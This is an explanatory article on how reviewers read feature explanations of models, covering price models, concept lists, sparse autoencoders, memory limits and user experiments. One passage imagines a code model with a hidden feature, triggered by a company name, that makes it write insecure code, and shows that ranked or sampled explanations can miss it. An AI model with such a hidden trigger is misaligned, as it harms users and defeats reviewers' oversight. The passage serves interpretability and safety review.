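# How people understand and judge explanations made of many model features

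## What a feature explanation is and what reviewers do with it

A feature explanation accounts for a machine learning model's behaviour in terms of features, the things the model responds to. A feature can be an input variable such as floor area, a word, a visual concept such as "bed", or a pattern of activity inside the model, as long as the explanation treats it as one unit. Interpretability researchers produce these explanations for reviewers, the people who use them to judge a model or one of its outputs. Reviewers have different purposes: a regulator may want to know why a lender's model turned down one applicant, a data scientist may be looking for a fault, and a manager may have a business decision to make. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that such differences make it harder to agree on what interpretability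 is. They also argue that nobody can set or measure it directly, because it is a hidden property with many influences and effects. Designers can control the number of features and how they appear on screen, and researchers can then observe what people manage to do with the explanation.

The simplest form is a feature list, which names features, often with their weights, but doesn't explain why they matter. If a price model gives bathrooms a large positive weight, the reviewer can see that it adds money for each bathroom, but not whether buyers pay for the bathrooms themselves or whether bathrooms are a sign of a large, well-kept apartment.

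A feature explanation may list input variables, human-named concepts or learned features. These three types come from different sources, and their numbers differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Input variables with weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their experiments around a model that predicts apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood from eight inputs. These are the floor area, the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the maintenance fee, the time on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model is a linear regression, so it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented weights, that a smaller version added only $200,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. It would predict a price of $1.3 million for an apartment with two bathrooms and 900 square feet.

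Here the list of features and their weights is the model, so a reviewer can calculate every prediction by hand, and the explanation leaves out nothing that the model does.

### Human-named concepts

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a weight for each pixel would mean little to anyone. A concept-based explanation instead explains a prediction by the presence or absence of named concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to produce one. Researchers run the trained classifier on a "probe" dataset, in which people have labelled the concepts in each image, then fit a formula that predicts the classifier's answer from those labels. The paper's example explains the answer "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts. The list starts with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa, and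 ends with −0.1 for a flower. If an image contains a bed, a sofa and a television (−0.9) but no other concept on the list, the weights add up to 2.0.

The explanation can only include concepts that are labelled in the probe dataset, however much the classifier relies on others. Broden, the dataset researchers use most, has labels for over 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures. The formula is also a second model, fitted to imitate the classifier. It records which concepts go together with the answer "bedroom", which is weaker than showing that the classifier detects a bed and uses it to reach that answer.

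### Learned features and superposition

A learned feature is one that researchers find inside the model, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, instead of choosing it beforehand. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number for a given input, and the numbers from one layer together form that layer's activation. Researchers need a tool to find features because a single neuron often doesn't stand for a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image models respond to a single recognisable thing, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Most neurons there are "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

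Their explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer of *n* neurons can fit only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with *n*. Using these extra directions causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in many others.

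Sharing one neuron between two features can still be useful when the features are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first feature pushes the neuron to +1 and the second pushes it to −1, so a later layer can distinguish them by sign. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero and both look absent. If each is present independently on one input in a hundred, this happens once in ten thousand inputs, whereas a neuron reserved for the first feature would miss the second once in a hundred.

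The saving therefore depends on sparsity, the condition that any one feature is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from small networks with artificial data to real ones. Sparsity is at least plausible for language. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, thinks a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of features, of which any given activation mixes only a few.

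### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and then tries to rebuild the original activation from that combination. In a simplified version of the notation that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use for language models of the Qwen3 family, the two steps are

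$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{c},$$

and training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1 .$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- **x** is the activation, a list of *n* numbers from one place in the model.
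- **f**(**x**) is a list of *m* numbers, one per learned feature, where *m* is much larger than *n*. Each number gives the strength of that feature on this input, and zero means that it is inactive.
- *E* and **b** are the weights and offsets of the encoder, which turns the activation into feature strengths. The function σ, in the basic version, replaces negative values with zero.
- *D* and **c** are the weights and offsets of the decoder. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature.
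- **x̂** is the rebuilt activation, and the first term of the objective is its squared distance from the original.
- ‖**f**(**x**)‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that sum.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild its input without separating the mixed features. Raising λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the combination shorter and more readable but loses information. Penalizing the sum of the activations, ‖**f**(**x**)‖₁, also shrinks the features that stay active. Newer designs, including those of He and colleagues and the one in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), replace this sum with ‖**f**(**x**)‖₀, the number of active features.

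The autoencoder produces a set of candidate features. Researchers choose the number of candidates, *m*, before training, so *m* does not measure how many features the model has, and an autoencoder may split one of the model's features into several. McDougall and colleagues call their units "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use. The units have no names at first, so a person, or more often another language model, has to write a feature label for each one, which is a short description of what the unit responds to.

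The set can run to thousands of features for a vision model and millions for a language model. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues extracted 7,680 learned features from each of five image models and 3,840 from a smaller sixth. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest set were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving about 12 million that were.

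### Explaining one output or the whole model

These totals are larger than what a reviewer has to read at one time. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the price of one apartment or the label on one image. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, or a large part of it, such as everything that makes a classifier output "bedroom".

With eight inputs, the difference between a global and a local explanation hardly matters. The list of weights is a global explanation, and a reviewer who fills in the values for one apartment has a local one. The same is true of the bedroom formula, although 37 terms are already a lot to take in at once. With learned features, a global list can have 12 million entries, which no one will read. A local list is far shorter, since fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in all three of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders.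 But that figure is for one token at one layer, and a paragraph of text has a hundred tokens or more. Researchers who explain a single output of a language model therefore select and group features, for instance in diagrams called attribution graphs, before they show them to anyone.

### Four measures of understanding

Studies of feature explanations ask people to do quite different things, and four measures cover most of them.

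Simulation means predicting what the model will output. In the apartment experiments, participants see the model and an apartment's eight values, then guess the price the model will predict. Their error is the distance between their guess and the model's prediction. For models that classify images, the score is the share of correct guesses.

Error detection means noticing that the model is wrong and correcting for it. Participants in the apartment experiments also estimated the actual sale price after seeing the model's prediction. Two of the twelve test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. An estimate far from the model's figure counts as a success for those two apartments but as a failure for ordinary ones, where following the model generally helps.

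Identification means working out what a feature responds to, and it applies mainly to learned features. Colin and colleagues show the participant a synthetic image that strongly activates one feature, nine real images that do the same, and heat maps of where the feature fires in each. The participant either clicks on the spot in a new image where the feature should fire or describes the feature in a few words. A program scores the click against a heat map, and random clicking scores 0.5 on average. It scores the description by its similarity to crops from the nine images. In earlier studies, participants picked which of two new images activates the feature. Colin and colleagues object that people can pass that test by elimination, knowing only what the feature does not respond to.

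Stated confidence or preference is what people report about themselves or the explanation. In the apartment experiments, participants used five-point scales to rate their confidence in their guess about the model, in the model's prediction and in their own estimate. Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people how many concepts they wanted in an explanation.

### Why a gain on one measure may not carry over

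Someone who can simulate a model perfectly can also reproduce its mistakes. Under the invented weights above, an apartment with three bathrooms, one bedroom and 700 square feet also comes out at $1.3 million. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't flag the odd layout. To catch the error, a reviewer has to notice the layout and know what buyers will pay for such a place, which is information the model lacks. A long list of weights may even get in the way, because people can hold so little in working memory. Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues declined to predict which presentation would help with the unusual apartments. They reasoned that better understanding might help people correct the model or might make them more willing to follow it.

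A reviewer may be capable of identification or simulation without being capable of both. They could add up the weights of features known only by number and predict the output without knowing what the features detect. They may also recognise at once that a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge but not know what the model does when it fires. Shi and colleagues make the related point that people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching it off, and check whether the output changes as expected.

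The quality of the explanation also limits how accurately people can predict a model's output. Someone who applies the bedroom formula perfectly will still guess wrong wherever the classifier's output differs from the formula's. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the features a reviewer could have consulted missed up to 35 per cent of it.

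Confidence is the least closely related to the rest, because a person can report it without understanding anything about the model. A short, tidy list may feel clear because it leaves out information that would have made the reviewer doubt the output.

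## What theories of memory and explanation predict

A common argument for short explanations is that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) apply this to models that use tabular data, arguing that nobody can take in a 500-column row at a glance and that someone who reads the columns one by one soon exceeds a working-memory limit of 7±2. That figure comes from a 1956 psychology paper, and later research has put the limit nearer four. Both estimates come from tests of what people remember after the material is gone, but a feature list normally stays on the screen while the reviewer uses it.

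### From seven items to four chunks

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment that both gave a figure near seven. In one, people had to identify a single stimulus from a set that varied in only one respect. Listeners never confused two or three pitches, but they often confused five or more. However many tones they heard, they could sort them into only about six classes without error. The limit was about five for loudness, five for brightness and four for the saltiness of a solution. So if a heat map shows strength by brightness alone, a reader can probably distinguish about five levels, unless a scale beside it allows direct comparison.

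The other experiments tested immediate memory by having people repeat a list they had just heard. Miller had expected memory to hold a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit decides between two equally likely options. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits and an English word about 10, so people who could recall seven digits should have managed only two or three words. But they recalled about five words, and about nine binary digits at one bit each. The number of items, which Miller called chunks, stayed roughly the same while the information in them varied several-fold.

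People can learn to put more into each chunk. A beginner in Morse code hears each short or long signal separately, then learns to hear letters, and later whole words. Miller also describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits. Eighteen binary digits become six items if each group of three gets a name from 0 to 7. Five or ten minutes of study increased people's spans, but by less than the regrouping should have allowed, apparently because they lost digits while they were still translating the previous group. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in both kinds of experiment by coincidence.

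Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that the underlying limit of short-term memory is three to five chunks. He defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use. Someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" can hold them as four chunks instead of twelve separate letters. People exceed the limit by using other resources, for instance by silently repeating five items of a list while they hold three more in attention. Cowan therefore bases his estimate on experiments that block such strategies, sometimes by making participants say one word over and over. Not all psychologists accept the limit of four, and Cowan lists seven rival views, including that short-term memory depends on elapsed time and that each task has its own limit.

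A chunk's size depends on how it was formed. Cowan sets no limit on the size of chunks that draw on long-term memory, and he cites research in which expert chess players held larger chunks than other players but no more of them. A group that someone forms on the spot can contain only about four items, because they must all be in attention at once. The number of chunks in a feature list therefore depends on the reviewer. An estate agent might read floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms as one chunk, the size of the apartment, while a newcomer reads four.

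Grouping can also lose information. In the formula for "bedroom", a bed counts towards the answer, while a coffee table and a sofa count against it. A reviewer who remembers only "furniture" loses this distinction. Experiments are needed to show whether naming each group helps reviewers on balance.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load theory applies the idea of limited capacity to learning. John Sweller set it out in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), which starts from evidence that experts differ from novices mainly in their schemas. A schema is organised knowledge that lets a person recognise a type of problem and know how to solve it. Novices often solve problems by looking for steps that narrow the gap between their present position and the goal. Sweller argues that this search takes up so much capacity that little remains for acquiring schemas, so a student can reach the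 right answer but learn hardly anything about that type of problem.

Similarly, a reviewer who searches 37 weights for the ones that apply to an image and adds them up may get the right total without learning what the classifier relies on in general. Later versions of the theory also distinguish load caused by a complex subject from load caused by poor presentation. If that distinction holds for feature explanations, a better layout should help even with the same number of features. But the theory is about students, and a reviewer who has to approve or reject one output may not need to learn anything lasting.

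### Why the memory span does not cap a list on the screen

Cowan excludes experiments in which the items remain visible during recall, because a person can report a few items, then look back and take in a few more. The total therefore doesn't measure how many items they held in memory at once. A reviewer with a feature list can also look back at it and take in a few features at a time.

George Miller also objected to this use of his work. Tufte (2003), in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, reproduces a letter in which Miller recalls that landscape architects had used his paper to promote local laws limiting the number of items on a billboard. Miller replied that seven was a limit on identifying simple stimuli and on immediate recall, and had no bearing on how much printed text a person can understand.

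Memory still matters when readers have to remember information from one place while looking at another. Andrew Nicholls makes this point in a comment on Tufte's page, about advice to split a crowded graph in two. If Boston is on the first graph and New York on the second, readers have to remember where Boston was to compare them. Splitting a feature list across several screens could make comparison harder in the same way, even though each screen would hold fewer items. Memory limits also apply more directly to conversation, where the listener can't always look back. Vakulenko, Savenkov and de Rijke (2020), in *Conversational Browsing*, drew on the estimate of about four when they studied how many concepts people put into one message.

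Karolczak and Stefanowski are probably right that a 500-column row is too much for most readers, but the memory span is not the reason. Their remedy is to show a few related features together as one recognisable pattern, which relies on chunking and could help anyway. The difficulty with 500 columns lies in reading them all and in working out how they act together. What a person can hold in mind, what they can read in the time available and what they can combine in one judgement are separate limits, and the last two grow with the number of features at very different rates:

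| Features | Reading time at one minute each | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 minutes | 28 |
| 32 | 32 minutes | 496 |
| 300 | 5 hours | 44,850 |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | 499,500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 16,700 hours | about 500 billion |

### Reading time and sampling

These reading times are only illustrative. One minute might be enough to read a learned feature's label and glance at a few examples of what activates it. At that rate, a million features would take one reviewer about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years of 2,000 hours each. At ten seconds per feature, they would still take about 1.4 years. A hundred reviewers could finish in about a month at the slower rate, so a large organisation could choose to read them all, but a single reviewer could not realistically do so.

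The obvious shortcut is to read a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of the million features, recognises any fault on sight, and finds none. If a share *p* of all the features is faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

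Up to about 1 per cent of the features, or 10,000, may therefore still be faulty. Any given feature also had only a 0.03 per cent chance of being in the sample.

Reading a random sample of 300 features takes five hours at a minute each. The resulting upper bound of 1 per cent on wrong labels is useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether the labels are generally accurate, but the sample is almost useless for finding a handful of dangerous features. If ten of the million features were dangerous, the sample would miss all ten about 99.7 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, the reviewer would need to read about 259,000 features, which would take more than two years of work at the same rate.

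Reviewers can improve their chances of finding problems by looking where they expect them, for example among features that are active on requests for dangerous information. But they then lose the 1 per cent statistical bound, which holds only for a random sample.

### Combining features

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can combine by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. For example, a second bathroom might add a lot to the price of a three-bedroom apartment but little to that of a studio, which is a two-way interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms. If the size of that difference also depended on the neighbourhood, the interaction would be three-way. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information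 is too much information?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics, who completed partial descriptions of the interactions shown alongside bar graphs. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

This is better evidence about on-screen explanations than the memory span is, because the participants had the information in front of them and still failed. But it applies only when people must consider all the variables together, and Halford and colleagues chose interactions because they are hard to break into smaller steps. A linear model has no interactions, so a reviewer can take the eight apartment inputs one at a time and write down a running total. The same method would work for 37 concepts or 500 columns, given enough time. The number of features matters less here than whether one feature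 changes the effect of another.

When features can interact, the number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone could check. A set of *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Thirty-two features, the most that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for a concept-based explanation, have 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, while 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs. Most pairs of learned features will never matter, because each feature is usually inactive and many pairs rarely occur together. But a list with one weight per feature doesn't show which pairs do matter.

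Dividing the work among reviewers helps much less here than it does with reading. If a hundred people each read a different 10,000 of a million features, they cover every feature, but the same person reads both features in only about 1 per cent of pairs.

### Selection and contrast

People can explain events that have far more causes than anyone could list. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on over 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to describe how they do it, and argues that AI researchers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete account of the causes. They select one or two, and cognitive biases influence the selection. They also explain by contrast. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of a particular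 alternative, which Miller calls the foil.

His example is an imaginary program that identifies arthropods from their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. When a user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs, where a beetle has six. In the table behind the example, spiders and beetles also differ in their wings and in the number and type of their eyes. The contrast rules out only the stinger, which neither has, and selection removes the eyes and wings. The answer would change with a different foil, because in the same table a fly differs from a beetle only in its number of eyes, but from a bee in its wings and its lack of a stinger.

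For a linear model, contrast can be exact. The difference between the predictions for two apartments, A and B, is

$$\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of input *i*, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are its values for the two apartments. Any input with the same value in both drops out, and the shorter explanation loses nothing that bears on the comparison. The invented apartment weights give the same price to an apartment with two bathrooms and 900 square feet as to one with three bathrooms and 700. The contrast between them is $200,000 for the extra bathroom minus $200,000 for the lost floor area. A reviewer who sees this learns that the model treats a third bathroom as a full substitute for 200 square feet, and may doubt that buyers would agree. Two separate lists of weights contain the same information, but the reviewer would have to work it out.

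Tim Miller also finds that a statistical pattern is an unsatisfying explanation unless the pattern itself is explained. When his imaginary user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labeled "spider". This gives a reason behind the feature, which a list that only named "legs" would lack. Other users might want a justification for relying on legs at all. On this account, a few features with reasons should satisfy people more than many features with weights. Satisfaction is a weak test, though, since Miller also says that the most likely explanation isn't always the one people find best.

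### What selection can hide from a safety reviewer

Tim Miller's survey mainly covers "everyday" explanations, which account for particular facts, rather than scientific explanations, which describe general relationships. He chose this focus because, he argues, users lose trust in a system when they can't understand a particular decision. But a safety reviewer often has no particular decision to start from. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no event to explain and no alternative outcome to contrast it with. The reviewer wants to know whether the model could do harm on some input that nobody has tried.

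Suppose a model for writing code has a learned feature that responds to the name of one company and makes the model write insecure code. On most requests the feature is inactive, so even a full list of the features that influenced the output won't include it. On a request with a similar company name, it may be weakly active and rank fortieth in influence. A full list would then include it, but an explanation that shows only the ten strongest features would not, and the reviewer couldn't tell from those ten that anything was missing.

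A defender of selection can reply that the reviewer might have overlooked the fortieth entry anyway, and that nobody would read a million entries. Some selection is unavoidable, so the disagreement is over how to select. Ranking features by their influence on the present output suits a user who wants to know why they got it. A safety reviewer would rather rank them by the harm they could do elsewhere, which is much harder to measure. Contrastive explanations help a reviewer who already suspects something and can ask why the model wrote this line instead of the standard secure one, but they don't help with a fault that nobody has thought of. Familiar causes may even make matters worse. Karolczak and Stefanowski point to research in which people's trust depends on how well an explanation fits what they already believe.

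Theory doesn't settle how list length affects error detection. Cognitive load theory suggests that a shorter list will free attention for noticing an unusual case, but shortening the list may also remove the feature that would have exposed it. The memory experiments can't establish the best length either, because they used tones, digits and words, and because the number of chunks in a feature list depends on what the reader already knows. To find out where extra features stop helping, researchers have to give people lists of different lengths and measure how well those people simulate the model and catch its errors.

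## Experiments that vary the number of features

Two studies have directly tested the effect of list length. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared two inputs with eight, and Ramaswamy and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 32 visual concepts. The studies used old models, a linear regression and a small image classifier, and neither used learned features. The results are still useful evidence about how people read lists, which has probably changed much less than the models have.

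### Two or eight inputs in a price model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four randomised experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before each one. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Two groups used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two used a model with eight inputs, including those two. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights and the other saw only its predicted prices. The fifth group had no model.

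All participants could see the same eight facts about each apartment, so the groups differed only in how many of those facts the model used and whether its weights were visible. The two-input model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For the eight-input model, the researchers kept those three numbers and fitted weights for the other six inputs. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same price for every apartment in the experiment but one. Any difference between the groups on the other apartments must therefore come from how the model was presented.

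Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual sale price of each. They then predicted the model's output and estimated the sale price for each of the twelve test apartments. The two with unusual layouts always came last.

On the ordinary apartments, the people who saw two weights were clearly the best at simulation. Seeing the weights did not help people simulate the eight-input model, and the group that saw all eight had the largest average error of the four groups. Yet the six extra inputs hardly affect the predicted price. For the last test apartment, they lower it from $1,516,000 to $1,475,960, so someone who ignored all six would still have given the right rounded answer. Participants could have discovered this by doing the full sum a few times, but the results suggest that few did.

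Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying its prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people to follow a two-input model with visible weights more closely than an eight-input model with hidden ones, but they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.5). That comparison changes both the number of inputs and the visibility of the weights. Their fuller analysis separates the two and indicates that people strayed slightly further from the model's prices when they saw its weights, while the number of inputs had no detectable effect. Participants still did much better with any of the four presentations than with no model.

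People reported more confidence in the two-input model with visible weights than in the eight-input model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates didn't reflect this greater confidence, and the difference in reported confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Visible weights and large errors

The last apartment tested error detection. It was an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input model's sum is

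$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000,$$

and $700,000 of that comes from the second and third bathrooms. Neither model takes account of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and after rounding both gave $1.5 million. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this excessive price than people who did not (*p* = 0.003). The weight that causes the mistake was on their screens, and they still corrected it less.

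The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The models priced it at about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. Showing the weights had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's price, although people who saw them ended up further from the sale price. The models had helped people price ordinary apartments, but here they pulled people towards a price that was far too high, and people without a model made better estimates.

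One objection to the first experiment is that New York prices are so high that people elsewhere can't tell a reasonable one from an absurd one. The second experiment, with 750 new participants, therefore divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten. The main results were the same. People who saw two weights were best at simulating the model but followed it no more closely than others did, and visible weights made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

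### Asking for an estimate first

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, began as an attempt to measure reliance on the model in a better way. A final estimate close to the model's price can mean that someone changed their mind, or that they would have given that figure anyway. Researchers who study advice distinguish these cases with a quantity called weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

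where *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's price and *u*₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half of the way, so the weight is 0.5.

In a pilot, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment just before they saw the model's price for it. Those who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's price, apparently because they had learned the weights and begun to use them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard this as a possible benefit of simple, visible models, but it meant the first estimates were no longer independent of the model. In the main experiment, participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model.

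Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-input model with visible weights and the eight-input model with hidden ones. Attributing the same prices to a "model" or a "human expert" also made no significant difference. Surprisingly, people who saw the weights were no longer detectably worse at correcting the pricing errors for either unusual apartment than people who did not.

Participants may have looked properly at each apartment because they had to form their own view first. But practice was also shorter, and the number beside their final estimate was their own first guess, whereas in the earlier experiments it was their guess at the model's price. There, people who could simulate the model well therefore saw a second figure that was much too high. People who could not see the weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too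 low and then saw that low guess as they made their final estimate. The third experiment doesn't show which change made the difference.

### Flagging the unusual cases

The fourth experiment dropped the simulation step to remove that second figure. All 800 participants used the two-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. Above the two unusual apartments, half of the people in each condition also saw a red message about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. One was the three-bathroom apartment from before. The other also had three bathrooms and one bedroom, but it was only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million.

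Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to both of the model's excessive prices (*p* < 0.001 for each). Everyone who got the message moved further from the model's prices, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Visible weights and the three-bathroom, one-bedroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
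| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before the model appeared | No detectable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-input model only, no simulation step | Less correction without a warning, no detectable difference with one |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results to information overload. They suggest that the numbers on the screen drew people's attention away from the apartment, so they missed its odd layout. If so, a message pointing out the layout would remove the disadvantage, as would looking at the apartment beforehand.

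The account is plausible, but "overload" is a strong word for two weights and a subtraction. If so short a list can overload people, its length is not the main cause. The earlier experiments also support this, though less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only the two-input model in the fourth experiment because the number of inputs had not seemed to affect error detection strongly. Their statistical tables show no significant effect of the number of inputs for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, a borderline one in the second (*p* = 0.045) and a clearer one in the third (*p* = 0.001). Having eight inputs rather than two may therefore matter somewhat, but there is stronger evidence that showing weights at all has an effect.

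The results also fit an explanation other than distraction. Someone who sees how the $1.5 million is made up may notice the three bathrooms but accept the price because the sum looks reasonable. The red message would help that person too, because it marks the layout as a reason for doubt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people whether they had noticed the layout. The last comparison also has a statistical weakness. It shows that a gap was significant in one group and not in another, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the gap became smaller. For the 350-square-foot apartment, a gap in the same direction may have remained (*p* = 0.10).

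Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, as ideas that need testing, that designers flag unusual cases, ask for the reviewer's own estimate first and hide a model's weights until the reviewer asks for them. The flags in their experiment were always right because the researchers had chosen the apartments and knew what was wrong with them. They had found the flaw by looking at the weights, which they mention as an argument for keeping models open to inspection. A working system would need an automatic way to spot unusual cases, and it would raise some false alarms and miss some faults.

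### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

Eight inputs is few compared with what explanations of image models can contain. Ramaswamy and colleagues reviewed existing concept-based methods and found explanations that used 112, 660 and 1,197 concepts. To find out how many concepts a person could use, they tested 125 people, also from Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

Each participant saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and ticked every concept present in the photograph. Formulas beside the list gave each concept a weight for each of four possible scenes, such as "bedroom". The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts and updated the four scores as the participant worked. The participant then chose the scene they thought the classifier would predict. Separate groups did this with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts and judged from ten example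 images for each scene.

| | Example images | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Median time per image | 11.6 s | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Time per concept | – | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Concepts present that people ticked (recall) | – | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy in predicting the classifier | 60.0% | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

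People with longer lists spent more time on each image but less on each concept (the median time divided by the number of concepts), and they missed a larger share of the concepts present. Their accuracy in predicting the classifier's output hardly changed. All three concept groups did only slightly better than the people who saw example images, and they took longer. Guessing at random among the four scenes would score 25 per cent.

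To calculate accuracy for the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the scene with the highest score, given the participant's ticks, as the prediction. Participants only had to recognise objects while the computer did the arithmetic, which makes long lists look easier to use than they would be on paper. But the task was also unusually hard in one way, because participants had to search the photograph for 32 concepts, whereas a normal explanation of one image would already list the concepts present.

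### Working through the bedroom score

The formula for "bedroom" that introduced concept-based explanations shows how recall can fall without much effect on accuracy. Suppose that a photograph contains a bed (+4.2), a windowpane (+0.8), a curtain (−0.3) and a table (−0.3). The score is

$$4.2 + 0.8 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 4.4 .$$

If the participant now notices a coffee table in the corner, which has a weight of −1.5, the score falls to 2.9. If the next-best scene scored 3.5 both before and after (an invented figure), the coffee table would change the predicted scene, but if it scored 2, the prediction would stay the same.

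Missing the bed would change the score by 4.2 and missing the curtain by only 0.3, but both mistakes lower recall by the same amount. Most of the 37 concepts on the list also have small weights. Ignoring signs, the 19 smallest are each 0.4 or less and add up to 5.3, not much more than the bed alone. If the weights in the experiment's lists were distributed similarly, people could overlook many of the added concepts and still arrive at the right scene.

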